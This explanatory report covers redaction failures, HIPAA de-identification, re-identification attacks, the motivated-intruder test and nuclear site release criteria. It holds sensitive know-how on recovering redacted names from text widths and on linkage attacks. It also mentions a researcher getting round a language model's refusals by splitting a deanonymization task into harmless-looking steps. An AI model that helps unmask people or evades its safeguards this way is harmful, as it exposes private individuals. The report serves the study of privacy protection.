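They measured the leak in bits, each of which halves the number of candidates. In a typeface such as Courier, where every letter has the same width, the gap reveals only the number of letters. This leaks 2.9 bits, which cuts the surname list to about 20,000. Other typefaces leak much more. The table shows results for simulated redactions of a surname in 10-point type. The third column is calculated from the second, and the last assumes that the attacker picks the most common surname that fits.

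| Typeface and software | Bits leaked | Surnames left, roughly | Chance of a correct guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times New Roman, width only | 8.2 | 500 | 28% |
| Times New Roman, Word 2007–2016 | 12.4 | 30 | 59% |
| Calibri, Word 2007–2016 | 14.8 | 5 | 81% |

Calibri leaks the most because its letters vary more in width. It was also Word's default typeface for years.

The attack worked less well on real documents. The researchers ran it on 778 redacted names in three collections of US government documents: files released under the Freedom of Information Act, reports by inspectors general, and a national security archive. For more than half of the names, no candidate fitted, usually because the name wasn't on the list or appeared in a different form. In the Freedom of Information files, the attack typically left several hundred candidates and produced a single name in only three cases. It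 did better on the nine redactions in the security archive, where the missing words were nationalities and the list had 509 entries. It narrowed five of those to a single answer.

The attack can only eliminate candidates, so its power depends on how short the list was to begin with. If the true name isn't on the list, the program may still return a confident-looking set of wrong ones, which Bland and colleagues estimate happened in about 17% of cases. But an attacker often knows something about the missing person. Thirteen bits are enough to single out one employee in a company of 8,000, and a staff directory is easy to find. (Linking released records to outside data is a subject of its own, which the report takes up later.)

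This method does not work on every redaction. Digits nearly always have the same width, so the gap reveals only how many there were. Long phrases have too many possible wordings to test. In a sample of 100 real redactions, though, 52 were personal names.

Turning the page into an image reduces the leak but doesn't stop it. In one test with 235,560 names, the exact positions distinguished 2,017 widths, or about 117 names per width. A 300-dot-per-inch image still distinguished 252, or about 935 names per width. The image may leak more than that, because the shades of grey at the edges of letters carry some extra information. The Epstein files were also images, and Wyatt points out that where the text is in Courier, a reader can count the missing letters by comparing the redacted line with the lines above and below.

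Blurring or pixelating text is less secure than covering it with a black box, because the altered pixels are calculated from the original letters. *On the (In)effectiveness of Mosaicing and Blurring as Tools for Document Redaction* recovered such text with a technique from speech recognition and concluded that neither method is viable for redaction.

The surrounding sentence also gives clues to the hidden text, and language models are good at filling in blanks. In the comments on Schneier on Security's *Using LLMs to Unredact Text* (2024), Bland mentioned trying this. The published paper called the predictions imprecise "given current models", but models have improved a lot since it came out in 2023. A model that suggests likely words, combined with a program that rejects those of the wrong width, would probably work better than either alone.

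### Hidden tabs and rows

In August 2023, someone used a public website to ask the Police Service of Northern Ireland (PSNI) how many officers it had at each rank. The PSNI's *What price privacy* describes how staff downloaded a spreadsheet from the personnel system, with one row per employee, and added worksheets to the same file to do the counting. When they had finished, they deleted the tabs they could see, but the original worksheet was not visible and stayed in the file. The force uploaded the file at 14:31 on 8 August.

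The hidden tab gave the surname, initials, rank and role of all 9,483 serving officers and staff, according to *PSNI facing a £750k fine following spreadsheet error* (2024) by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator. Paramilitaries in Northern Ireland have murdered police officers, and the regulator described a "tangible fear of threat to life".

The file had gone through quality control, but the team that prepared it, the head of that team and the official who approved its release each inspected only the visible tab, according to the National Law Review. The official also chose to release the spreadsheet itself after technical problems converting it to a Word document. Infosecurity Magazine's *Widespread Security Flaws Blamed for Northern Ireland Police Data Breach* reports that six staff members missed the hidden tab. Extra reviewers added very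 little protection because they all made the same check.

The regulator fined the force £750,000 in a *Penalty Notice* (2024) dated 26 September. The law firm Kennedys, in *Police Service of Northern Ireland's £750,000 fine*, also reports about 7,000 civil claims, with damages and costs that could reach £140 million.

In February 2022, an official at the UK Ministry of Defence sent a spreadsheet outside the government's authorised systems. It held data on 18,714 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain, many because they had worked with British forces, as Civil Service World's *'Serious departmental error'* (2025) reports. The official thought the file contained about 150 names. *Breach of Trust* (2025), an article by the DataBreach.com team, reports that the rest were in hidden rows.

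The government discovered the leak only in mid-August 2023, about a week after the Northern Ireland upload. A court then issued a super-injunction, which barred the press from reporting the leak or the injunction itself (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *Ministry of Defence -v- Global Media and Entertainment Limited and others*). A judge lifted it on 15 July 2025. Bancroft's *Catastrophic MoD data breach that put up to 100,000 lives at risk* reports that by then Britain had secretly brought in more than 16,000 Afghans under a £7 billion scheme.

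PDFs can also contain hidden data. In the Epstein release, Wyatt found a metadata record that ordinary PDF software could no longer find, because a later revision of the file had stopped referring to it. The record showed only which programs the department had used and when. But the department had made some effort to strip metadata, and the record was still in every randomly chosen file that Wyatt checked for it.

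### Checking the file that goes out

The safest procedure is to remove the secret before making the PDF. The US National Security Agency tells its staff to replace the sensitive words in the original Word document with meaningless ones, then create the PDF. Word then calculates every width and shift from the replacement words. Bland and colleagues think this is probably the only perfectly secure method, but it changes the document, which courts and freedom of information laws may not allow. Where the text has to stay unchanged, the researchers recommend blacking out the whole line containing the name.

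The Justice Department converted pages to images, burned the boxes into the pixels and replaced photographs with plain bitmaps that carry no camera data. For spreadsheets, an agency can export the sheet it means to release as a CSV file, a plain text format that holds only one sheet. This would have kept the Northern Ireland personnel list out of the release. The hidden rows in the Afghan file would still have been exported, but anyone who opened the CSV file would have seen them.

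Even with a sound procedure, the agency needs to check the exact file it is about to publish. Knowing which tool it used isn't enough, because the same tool can give different results. Adobe's redaction tool turned pages into images in one test by Bland and colleagues, but left the exact widths and shifts in the file when they postponed saving. Looking at the page isn't enough either, since every document in this section looked properly redacted.

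A reviewer can check for covered text in a minute by copying everything out of the PDF, pasting it into an empty document and searching for the names that should be gone. In a spreadsheet, the reviewer unhides every tab, row and column. Finding earlier revisions and stray metadata requires specialist software, preferably more than one program. When Wyatt ran two common tools on the Epstein files, one counted 209 files in an old version of the PDF format and the other counted 3,817 because it ignored later revisions.

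None of these checks would reveal that a reader can work out a name from the size of its gap, because the name is no longer in the file. To test for that, the agency would have to run the attack itself, with a list of people a reader might suspect. If only a few of their names fit the gap, the agency should black out more of the line.

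## Expert determination of de-identified health records

Readers may still be able to identify patients after a hospital has removed every trace of the patients' names from their records. If one row describes a 91-year-old woman who lives in a small town and has acid reflux, her neighbours probably know who she is. Removing more of the row would protect her, but researchers want the records for the ages, places and diagnoses they contain.

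In the United States, the Privacy Rule of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) restricts what hospitals, insurers and their contractors can do with records that identify a patient. The rule doesn't apply to de-identified records (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so under HIPAA a hospital can publish or sell a de-identified file without asking the patients. Patients' privacy therefore depends a lot on who decides that a file is de-identified, and how they decide.

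### Safe Harbor and expert determination

The rule gives hospitals two ways to de-identify health records. The current wording of both is in *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, a page of the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

The first route is *Safe Harbor*. The hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier of the patient and the patient's relatives, employers and household members. Most are obvious, such as names, phone numbers, medical record numbers and photographs of the face. Places and dates cause researchers more trouble. The hospital has to remove any location smaller than a state, except the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area those digits cover. It can keep only the year of a date, and it has to report all ages over 89 as "90 or older". The last kind is any other unique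 number, characteristic or code. The hospital also must not actually know that the remaining information could identify someone.

A clerk can follow this list without knowing any statistics, but the resulting records still carry some risk of re-identification. The Office for Civil Rights in the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces the rule. Its *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012) cites an estimate that about 0.04% of US residents, or roughly 120,000 people in a country of 300 million, have a unique combination of birth year, sex and three-digit ZIP code. For full birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code, the estimate is over 50%.

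The second route is *expert determination*. Someone with appropriate knowledge and experience of accepted statistical methods must find only a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient from the file, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. The expert must also document the methods and results.

### What the guidance leaves to the expert

An expert needs no particular degree or licence. The HHS Office for Civil Rights would review the expert's training and experience in an enforcement case, so a hospital might learn only then that its expert didn't qualify.

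The office also declined to put a number on "very small" risk. It reasoned that the risk depends on the file's setting as well as its contents, and that a level acceptable in one setting may not suit another. The expert therefore sets the limit and decides whether the file meets it. The Network for Public Health Law (2020) likewise found no uniform standard.

Experts judge the risk of re-identification relative to an "anticipated recipient", much as data erasure is judged relative to a level of effort. An expert can assume less risk from a university with no access to patient lists than from a data broker with millions of names. The price of public records also matters. In the guidance's example, voter registration lists were free in North Carolina but cost over $15,000 in Wisconsin, so the same file might be riskier to share in North Carolina.

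The expert's finding was about the university and may be wrong if the file goes to the broker. HIPAA doesn't restrict de-identified records, so the university can pass the file on unless a contract forbids it, and the guidance doesn't require a contract.

Time can undermine a finding in the same way, as computers improve and new sources of names appear. The rule sets no expiry date, but some experts add one. They estimate how fast computing power and outside data will change, and certify the file for a period they consider safe. When the period ends, an expert examines future releases, such as next month's update. Copies already in circulation stay there, and the guidance doesn't treat them as unsafe merely because the date has passed.

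A hospital may also want two versions of the same records, perhaps one with exact locations and five-year age bands, and another with exact ages and vague locations. Each might be safe alone, but if both include the same unusual series of laboratory results, someone with both versions could match the rows and recover a patient's exact age and location. The expert has to rule this out before certifying both.

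### Rating the fields

The expert usually starts by asking which fields an outsider could use to find a patient. The HHS Office for Civil Rights describes three properties to look for:

- *Replicability* is how consistently a value recurs for the same person. A birth date never changes, while blood glucose varies from one test to the next.
- *Availability* is whether outside sources list the same value next to a name. Birth and marriage registers do this for birth dates, but laboratory results rarely appear with names outside health care.
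- *Distinguishability* is how far the value narrows down the candidates. Sex alone narrows them very little, but sex combined with an exact birth date and a ZIP code narrows them a lot.

A field is dangerous when it has all three properties. A blood test result measured to two decimal places might be unique in the country, but it is useless to someone without a list of names and results to compare it with.

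This rating depends on the expert's knowledge of outside sources, so it has the same completeness problem that arms inspectors face. An expert can check every source on a list and still miss one that isn't on it, such as a local newspaper that reported on the patient's accident.

### A worked example

Suppose that a hospital wants to release the diagnoses of 61 patients, with their age, sex and ZIP code. The expert decides that outsiders could know the last three but not the diagnosis. With exact ages, many patients would be the only one of their kind, so the expert begins with ten-year bands and counts the patients who look alike:

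| Age | Women, 00001 | Women, 00002 | Men, 00001 | Men, 00002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30–39 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 40–49 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| 50–59 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 6 |

If a group has k members, someone who knows that a particular person is in it has a 1/k chance of picking that person's row. The smallest group has two men in their thirties from ZIP code 00001, so the highest risk is 1/2.

The expert can lower the risk by *generalizing*, which means replacing a value with a vaguer one. Merging the two ZIP codes into 0000\* leaves groups of 7, 11 and 14 women and 7, 11 and 11 men. The smallest group now has seven members, and the highest risk is 1/7, or about 0.14. Next, the expert merges the two younger age bands:

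| Age | Women, 0000\* | Men, 0000\* |
|---|---|---|
| 30–49 | 18 | 18 |
| 50–59 | 14 | 11 |

The smallest group has reached 11, for a highest risk of 1/11, or about 0.09. Statisticians call this file 11-anonymous.

Starting from the six groups, the expert could also have reached this goal by keeping the ten-year bands and removing sex, which would have made the smallest group 14. Another option was to delete all 14 patients in their thirties and keep everything else. The best choice depends on whether the researchers care more about sex, age or the number of patients, so it can't be specified in advance in a fixed list.

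The expert also has to decide which risk to report. The average risk over all patients is the number of groups divided by the number of records, because the k patients in a group each have a risk of 1/k, which adds up to 1 per group. The average is 12/61, or about 0.20, for the first table and 4/61, or about 0.07, for the last. The highest risk is the safer figure to report, because the average can be low even when one patient remains exposed. Under the guidance, the expert should try to find the most vulnerable record.

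All of these figures assume that the intruder knows the person is in the file. If the intruder doesn't know this, the risk depends on how many people in the population match the record. The guidance gives the example of a file with one 25-year-old man from a region where five such men live. The true risk is nearer to 1/5, but an expert without population figures has to assume that the man is unique, and may delete his record.

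A low 1/k doesn't guarantee secrecy either. If all 11 men in their fifties have the same diagnosis, anyone who knows that a neighbour is among them learns his diagnosis without knowing which row is his. The rule's test is whether a recipient could *identify* someone, so a file with this flaw might still pass.

### The chance that anyone tries

Many experts then multiply by the chance that somebody makes an attempt:

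risk = (chance of an attempt) × 1/k

For a file on a public website, a cautious expert assumes that someone will try to re-identify the records, so the first factor is 1. For a file sent to one university under a contract forbidding re-identification, the expert might set the factor at 1 in 5. The file whose smallest group has seven members would then have a risk of about 0.03, and the expert wouldn't need to merge the age bands.

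This step is reasonable in principle, because contracts and locked rooms do deter people. The guidance lets experts take such agreements into account. But the chance of an attempt is usually a guess, and the result is sensitive to it. With the first table, where the smallest group has two men, a guess of 1 in 5 gives a risk of 0.10, which is above 0.09. A guess of 1 in 6 gives 0.083, and the hospital can release the table as it is. It would be hard to prove either guess wrong. (How often real intruders succeed is a separate question, which experiments can answer better.)

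### Where the number 11 comes from

The figure of 11 comes from rules for published tables. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs federal health insurance for older Americans, doesn't let users of its data publish counts of patients from 1 to 10. The smallest nonzero count they can publish is 11, and 1/11 is about 0.09. The European Medicines Agency and Health Canada later adopted 0.09 as the threshold for clinical trial documents they publish. Other agencies use other minimums, often 5. The HHS Office for Civil Rights mentions several such policies without endorsing a value of k.

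The threshold of one in eleven is a convention that experts borrowed, and most people wouldn't call a risk that large "very small". If a file held 1.1 million records in groups of 11, someone who had a complete list of names and guessed one for each record would be right about 100,000 times. They wouldn't know which guesses were right, though, and this is most of the protection the method offers.

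### Who checks the expert

The organisation that wants to release the data normally chooses and pays the expert. The rule doesn't require independence, so the expert can be an employee. The HHS Office for Civil Rights says the process may take several rounds before the expert and the hospital's data managers agree on a solution. It also says that a file's usefulness doesn't affect whether it meets the standard. But data managers want detail, and an expert who requires more of it to be removed than a competitor would may lose the next contract.

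Outsiders can't tell how often this pressure changes the result, because the rule doesn't require anyone to publish or register a determination. The hospital only has to keep the documentation and show it to the office on request. CHHS's *Appendix A*, a template from California's health agency, gives some idea of what the documentation may contain, with five steps from checking for personal characteristics to a final expert review. The last step already contains the rule's sentence that the risk is very small. An expert who disagrees has to delete that sentence, though it may be there only as a reminder of the standard.

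None of the federal enforcement programmes targets de-identification. In *Update on HIPAA and Other Health Information Privacy and Security Developments*, Greene and Noonan (2026) count 54 completed actions over patients' access to their own records and 13 over missing or inadequate analyses of security risks. Noonan is a deputy director of the enforcement office. Audits that began in December 2024 cover the rules most relevant to hacking and ransomware. The lack of cases might mean that experts do good work, but we would also expect no cases if nobody checked.

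HHS had not changed any part of section 164.514, which contains the test, since June 2013, according to the eCFR amendment history current to July 2026. On 19 November 2026, HHS published a large revision of the Privacy Rule, which takes effect on 19 January 2027. *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) describes a 15-day limit for giving patients their records and new provisions on health apps. According to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's auditors, HHS aimed to improve patients' access and the coordination of care. Its stated aims don't include stricter de-identification.

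Some other authorities restrict health data even after it has been de-identified. Greene and Noonan describe a Justice Department rule of January 2025 that bars the sale of health data on more than 10,000 Americans to China, Russia and four other countries, even if the data is de-identified. California requires contracts for the sale of de-identified patient data to forbid re-identification and to bind later recipients to terms at least as strict. The California requirement partly addresses the problem of the changing recipient, which HIPAA leaves open.

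### The case for judgement

Defenders of expert determination can point out that Safe Harbor's fixed list excludes some harmless data and lets some identifying data through. A table of flu cases by county and month may reveal nothing about anyone, yet CHHS gives counts by county or by month as examples that fail Safe Harbor. A study of infections after surgery needs exact dates, which Safe Harbor removes from every record regardless of the risk. But a file can pass with a rare diagnosis, a birth year and a state in the same row, provided nobody at the hospital actually knows that this identifies the patient. An expert can keep the dates and remove the rare diagnosis. The expert route permits release "in any form" if the risk is very small, as HHS explained in connection with a workshop it held in 2010.

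A list also goes out of date. This one dates from 2000 and includes fax numbers but not genetic sequences. An expert can respond to a new source of names as soon as it appears, without waiting for HHS to revise a regulation. A reviewer can then dispute the reasoning in the expert's written analysis, which a completed checklist doesn't provide.

These are good arguments for the method, and the worked example supports them. They defend the institution less well, because the written analysis helps only if someone other than the hospital reads it. Anyone who receives a Safe Harbor file can check most of the 18 identifiers from the columns. The recipient of an expert-certified file can count the groups. But unless the hospital shares the report, the recipient can't see which outside sources the expert considered, how likely the expert assumed a re-identification attempt to be, or when the certificate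 expires.

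## Re-identification attacks and the motivated-intruder test

An expert who certifies a file of health records is predicting how successful an intruder would be at identifying the people in it. Researchers have checked such predictions by trying to identify people themselves, usually with a *linkage attack*, which matches the records to another file that contains names.

The best-known attack dates from the 1990s. The Group Insurance Commission, which bought health insurance for Massachusetts state employees, had released claims data on about 135,000 patients without their names and addresses. Governor William Weld assured the public that this protected their privacy. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, knew that Weld lived in Cambridge and bought the city's voter list for $20. Both files gave birth date, sex and ZIP code. Six people in Cambridge had Weld's birth date, three of them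 were men, and Weld was the only one of the three in his ZIP code, so Sweeney could identify his medical records.

*Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) explains why ZIP code, sex and date of birth were enough to single people out. Five ZIP codes, two sexes and 365 birthdays in each of 100 years make 365,000 possible combinations, and the list had only 54,805 voters, so most voters had a unique combination.

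But Cambridge had nearly 96,000 residents, so the list left out about 41,000 of them. If those people were spread evenly over the same combinations, there was roughly a one-in-ten chance that one of them shared Weld's. Newspapers had covered Weld's public collapse in 1996, which made the match easier to confirm. A match for an ordinary patient would have been probable but unconfirmed.

### Unique records and named people

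Sweeney then estimated how many Americans the same three facts would single out. Data Privacy Lab's *Identifiability Project* reports 87%, or 216 million of the 248 million people in the 1990 census. The figure was 53% with the town in place of the ZIP code, and 18% with the county. In *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, Golle repeated the calculation on the 2000 census and got 63% using the ZIP code.

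Such estimates are sensitive to how many people live in each ZIP code. If n people of the same sex and birth year live there, the chance that a given one of them shares a birthday with none of the others is:

(364/365)ⁿ⁻¹

This is 87% for 50 people and 63% for 170. Either figure is high enough to rule out publishing all three facts about a patient.

But neither study identified anyone by name. To do so, an intruder also needs a list of names that includes the person and has the details right. Most files cover only a sample of the population, and the epidemiologist Barth-Jones (2020) points out that a record unique in a sample may match several people outside it.

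In 2019, Luc Rocher and colleagues addressed the sampling problem with a statistical model of the whole population. *Anonymous Until It Isn't*, by Evans, reports their result that 15 demographic attributes would correctly re-identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset. This undermines the defence that a detailed file is safe because it is only a sample. But the figure is an estimate from a model, and it assumes that the intruder already knows all 15 attributes of the target.

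The Netflix case shows a particularly wide gap between how many records are unique and how many are matched to named people. In 2006 the company published the film ratings of about 500,000 subscribers without their names. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov calculated that eight ratings would single out 99% of the records, even if two of the ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. Two ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough for 68%, and a colleague could easily learn that much in conversation. When they compared the file with about 50 public profiles on the film site IMDb, they proposed two matches. *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) lists both as unverified.

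Australia made a similar mistake with medical data. In August 2016 its health department published billing records for a 10% sample of the population, about 2.9 million people. It withdrew the file the next month, after researchers at the University of Melbourne found they could reverse the encryption of the doctors' ID numbers, but it could not recall copies that people had already downloaded. In 2017 the same team showed that a few known facts, such as the dates of operations or births, could single out a patient's record. They found unique records that matched public information about seven prominent Australians. Because the file covered only a tenth of the population, any of these records could have belonged to someone else, although that becomes unlikely when several dates match.

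### Tests on properly de-identified records

Weld's records included a full birth date and a five-digit ZIP code, so they would fail today's Safe Harbor rule. In a test that HHS commissioned, Kwok and Lafky compared 15,000 hospital admission records that met the rule with a marketing file on 30,000 people. They found 20 suspected matches, of which two were correct, or 0.013% of the hospital records.

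El Emam and colleagues searched for every published attack in which someone had re-identified people, and found 14. On average, the attackers re-identified 26% of the records, and 34% in attacks on health data. But only two of the 14 attacks were on data that had been de-identified to an accepted standard, and of those two, only Kwok and Lafky's was on health records. In another of the 14, reporters identified a woman from search logs published by AOL, which included her searches for her own town and name.

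This is a strong reply to anyone who cites the famous attacks as proof that de-identification fails. It is much weaker as proof that de-identification works, because that claim rests on one test. El Emam and colleagues say the evidence is insufficient to judge. The averages don't mean much, since the confidence interval for health data runs from 0 to 74%. El Emam and colleagues disclosed in a *Correction* (2015) that he had founded Privacy Analytics, a company in the field, and that all of them did paid consulting on de-identification.

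Critics' figures on de-identification have also been inflated, sometimes by other people. In 2013 Sweeney's team tried to name volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, who had posted their genetic data online. According to Schneier (2013), in *Reidentifying Anonymous Data*, 579 of the 1,130 volunteers had given their ZIP code, birth date and sex. The team named 241 of them, and the project confirmed 97% of the names. A critique published by the Petrie-Flom Center (2013) objected that the count included people whose own uploaded files already contained their names. It also quoted a website that reported a success rate of "84 to 97 percent", although the team had named only 21% of the volunteers it reviewed.

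A later experiment is stronger evidence against Safe Harbor. Kwok and Lafky used only demographic fields, such as age and sex. Sweeney, Yoo and colleagues used data from a study of pollution in 50 California homes, edited to meet Safe Harbor (*Re-identification Risks in HIPAA Safe Harbor Data*). Two of them acted as attackers, and colleagues who held the participants' names scored the results. For $35, the attackers bought a property tax register that listed the rooms, bathrooms and owners of each house in one neighbourhood. They correctly named eight of the 32 participants there (25%). When the data gave birth years only in bands of 10 or 20 years, they named one.

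The sample is small, and hospital records rarely include details such as the number of bathrooms in a patient's home. But the experiment shows that the re-identification rate under Safe Harbor depends on what else is in the file and whether someone sells a register with the same details, so the 0.013% figure can't be assumed for every file that meets the standard. In Health Data Management's *Data Re-Identification Remains Risk Despite HIPAA Safeguards*, Deven McGraw, then a deputy director at HHS, replied to critics that the rule never aimed for zero risk. That reply is fair when the rate is two matches in 15,000, but it doesn't justify a rate of eight in 32.

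There is less evidence on files that meet a numerical risk threshold. Branson, Good and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report*, tested an eye-drop trial report that had been anonymized under the European and Canadian guidance for publishing such reports. The testers targeted 500 American patients and found six suspected matches. In earlier tests that Branson and colleagues list, 10% to 28% of suspected matches proved correct, depending on the data. At those rates, one or two of the six would be correct. The team included employees of Novartis and Privacy Analytics, so an independent repeat would be useful.

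### What the motivated intruder may do

British regulators ask organisations to try such an attack before they release data. A court case strongly influenced this idea. In 2005 a campaign group, the ProLife Alliance, asked the UK Department of Health for detailed abortion statistics. The department withheld all counts below ten, and in 2011 the High Court found its approach overly cautious. According to Tudor, Cornish and Spicer (2013), in *Intruder Testing on the 2011 UK Census*, the decisive factor was the department's lack of practical evidence that anyone could identify the women.

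In 2012 the ICO, the data protection regulator, recommended the *motivated intruder* test. The intruder is a hypothetical competent person without inside knowledge or specialist skills who tries to identify people in anonymized data. Osborne Clarke's *ICO publishes anonymisation code of practice* describes the 2012 intruder as someone who also doesn't commit crimes or use specialist equipment.

The ICO's final guidance of March 2025, *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, assumes a more capable intruder, who can use libraries, the electoral roll, the Land Registry, press archives, genealogy sites, social media and AI chatbots. The intruder can also question people who know the target, advertise to find them, and combine the file with other anonymised releases. For valuable data such as financial records, the organisation should consider intruders with specialist skills who are prepared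 to break the law.

The guidance lets organisations ignore purely hypothetical risks. It doesn't count an educated guess as identification, even if the guess is right, because the intruder needs some certainty that the record belongs to a particular person. It also treats doctors and financial advisers who are bound by professional confidentiality as unlikely intruders, unless they have a motive to break the rules.

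An organisation can run the test with its own staff, outsiders, or both. Outsiders may know about data sources the staff have overlooked, which helps with the completeness problem. The organisation then has to document and justify its decision, and reconsider it when new attacks, datasets or recipients appear. In the ICO's example, a public authority answers the same yearly request for statistics three times but refuses the fourth, because the programme now has fewer participants and press reports have made people more curious about them.

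The guidance describes an acceptable re-identification risk as "sufficiently remote" and, much like HIPAA's "very small" standard, gives no number. Unlike HIPAA's standard, it includes a test, which produces a list of attempts and results that someone else can examine. The ICO has had the guidance under review since a new data law passed in June 2025.

### Eighteen intruders and a census

Tudor and colleagues ran one of the most thorough intruder tests for the Office for National Statistics (ONS) before it published the 2011 census tables for England and Wales. Some tables covered areas with as few as 40 households. To protect people, the ONS had swapped the records of a small share of households with those of similar households elsewhere, so the only widowed man in his thirties in a table might actually live in a different area.

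The team recruited 18 intruders, nearly all ONS staff because the data was still secret. Each spent about three and a half hours on 89 of the riskiest tables, most of them about their own area. They had a second laptop with internet access, a guide to finding people online, and up to £50 for paid websites. For each person they claimed to have identified, they recorded the name and address, the table cell, and how confident they were. The team then traced the cell to a record and compared it with the scanned census form.

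The intruders made more than 50 claims, and about 45% were correct:

| Intruder's confidence | Share of claims that proved right |
|---|---|
| At least 80% | 47% |
| 60–79% | 67% |
| 40–59% | 38% |
| 20–39% | 11% |
| Under 20% | None |

The intruders were right in 61% of claims about themselves or their families and 36% of claims about neighbours. Some had forgotten what they wrote on their own forms. Only one claim came from finding someone online and then looking for them in the tables, and it was wrong. Very few intruders learned anything new about the people they recognized.

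The ONS wanted "sufficient uncertainty", which Tudor and colleagues took to mean that most claims should be wrong. The tables passed narrowly. The claims made with 60–79% confidence would have failed if judged separately, but the numbers are small, so that may be chance. The team used the results to decide which tables to review before publication. The intruders knew more about census data than most people do, but they had only an afternoon, and a stalker would probably spend longer.

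### Whose means of identification count

The organisation that releases a file can usually identify everyone in it, because it still has the original. If that ability counted, hardly any file would be anonymous. In *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide whose ability to identify people matters.

The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for failing banks, collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank. It sent 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, each with a random code in place of the author's name. Only the board had the key linking codes to names. Some authors complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU bodies, argued that the comments were personal data for anyone who held them,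 as long as the key existed.

The court disagreed. The comments might not be personal data in Deloitte's hands, as long as Deloitte could neither undo the coding nor identify the commenters another way, such as by cross-checking other information. If a recipient passes such data to someone who can identify the people, it is personal data for that transfer and for anything the new holder does with it. But the duty to tell people who will receive their data applies when the board collects it, so that duty depends on whether the board can identify them. The court set aside the lower court's judgment and sent the case back.

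Under this ruling, a certificate that a file is anonymous makes sense only if it names the recipient. The court also regards identification as unlikely if the law forbids it or if it would take disproportionate time, cost and labour. The ICO's guidance is stricter about illegal identification because it considers intruders who break the law. Both approaches depend on how much work identification takes, and the amount of work is falling quickly.

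### Language models as intruders

Older linkage attacks needed two files with matching columns, such as birth date and ZIP code. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, showed that language models can work from ordinary text. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, and removed the names, links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify each person. It named 226 of them (67%) correctly, got 25 wrong, and mostly declined to guess at the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

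These users had never tried to hide, so they were easier to find than most anonymous people. A more realistic test used interviews with scientists that the AI company Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. Li had already identified six of 24 scientists by splitting the task into harmless-looking steps that the model wouldn't refuse. Lermen and colleagues didn't need to split up the task. Their agent identified nine of 33 scientists and got two wrong, as far as they could tell by checking the matches by hand.

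To test the method on a larger scale, they matched 987 LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts in four steps:

1. A model summarizes what each person's posts reveal, such as jobs, places and interests.
2. Software converts the summaries into lists of numbers, so that similar people have similar numbers, and picks the 100 closest accounts for each profile.
3. A model compares those accounts with the profile and chooses one, or none.
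4. A stronger model checks the choice and states its confidence. The attacker discards the answers below some threshold.

With the threshold set so that 99% of the remaining answers were correct, the method found 45.1% of the accounts, while an adaptation of the Netflix attack found 0.1%. Results were much worse when the models had only film discussions. At 90% accuracy, they matched 3.1% of people who had mentioned one film in both sets of posts, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

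The fourth step matters because much of the protection in older releases came from the intruder's uncertainty. In the census test, people who were almost sure were right only about half the time. A model that abstains when it is likely to be wrong gives the intruder a short list of names that are nearly all correct.

Lermen and colleagues think the models make the search cheap but don't find clues that a skilled investigator would miss. The £50 that each census intruder could spend would now pay for at least a dozen searches, and the person typing the request needs no investigative skill. Newer models have overtaken those used in the experiments, such as GPT-5.2, so the results probably understate what an ordinary intruder can do today.

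None of these experiments attacked a de-identified hospital file. If 11 rows are identical, no model can be used to work out which one belongs to a given patient. But the expert's 1/k calculation counts only the fields that outsiders could plausibly know. A patient may have mentioned a knee operation on one forum and a drug reaction on another. An expert could once treat those details as practically unavailable, because nobody would read thousands of posts to collect them. That assumption is no longer safe, so older certificates that relied on it aren't safe either.

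Hospitals can instead keep the records on a secure system, where approved researchers can analyse them but can't bring in other files to match against them. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* found no published re-identification method that works under those conditions.

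## Statistical surveys for releasing former nuclear sites

When a company closes a reactor or a factory that used radioactive material, it usually wants to give up its licence and sell the land. A regulator has to decide whether people can safely live there. An expert who certifies health records has to choose what counts as a "very small" risk, but for land the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has set a numerical limit. Surveyors can also measure the ground, and they know roughly how often their test will be wrong, provided the samples are collected honestly.

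### From a dose to a concentration

According to the eCFR's *Radiological criteria for unrestricted use*, the NRC accepts a site for any use if the radioactivity left there adds no more than 25 millirem a year to a person's radiation dose. Americans get about 300 millirem a year from natural sources. The limit applies to the average member of the critical group, the people likely to receive the most radiation from the site, and includes any dose from drinking the groundwater. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Radiological criteria for unrestricted use* (2012) requires the owner to use the year with the highest dose in the first 1,000 years.

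The owner must also reduce the radioactivity as far below the limit as reasonably achievable. In 2026 the NRC proposed removing such requirements from its regulations.

No instrument can measure the dose that somebody will receive in 300 years, so the owner converts the dose limit into a concentration limit for each radionuclide (radioactive form of an element). The conversion relies on a model of how people might use the land, which might assume that a family lives on the site, breathes its dust, eats vegetables from the garden and drinks from a well. Suppose the family would receive 0.18 millirem a year for each becquerel (one atomic decay per second) of cobalt-60 in a kilogram of soil. A dose limit of 25 millirem a year then gives a concentration limit of 25/0.18, or about 140 becquerels per kilogram.

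If the soil contains several radionuclides, their combined dose must stay within the 25 millirem limit. A sample with half the permitted amount of one and 60% of the permitted amount of another is over the limit.

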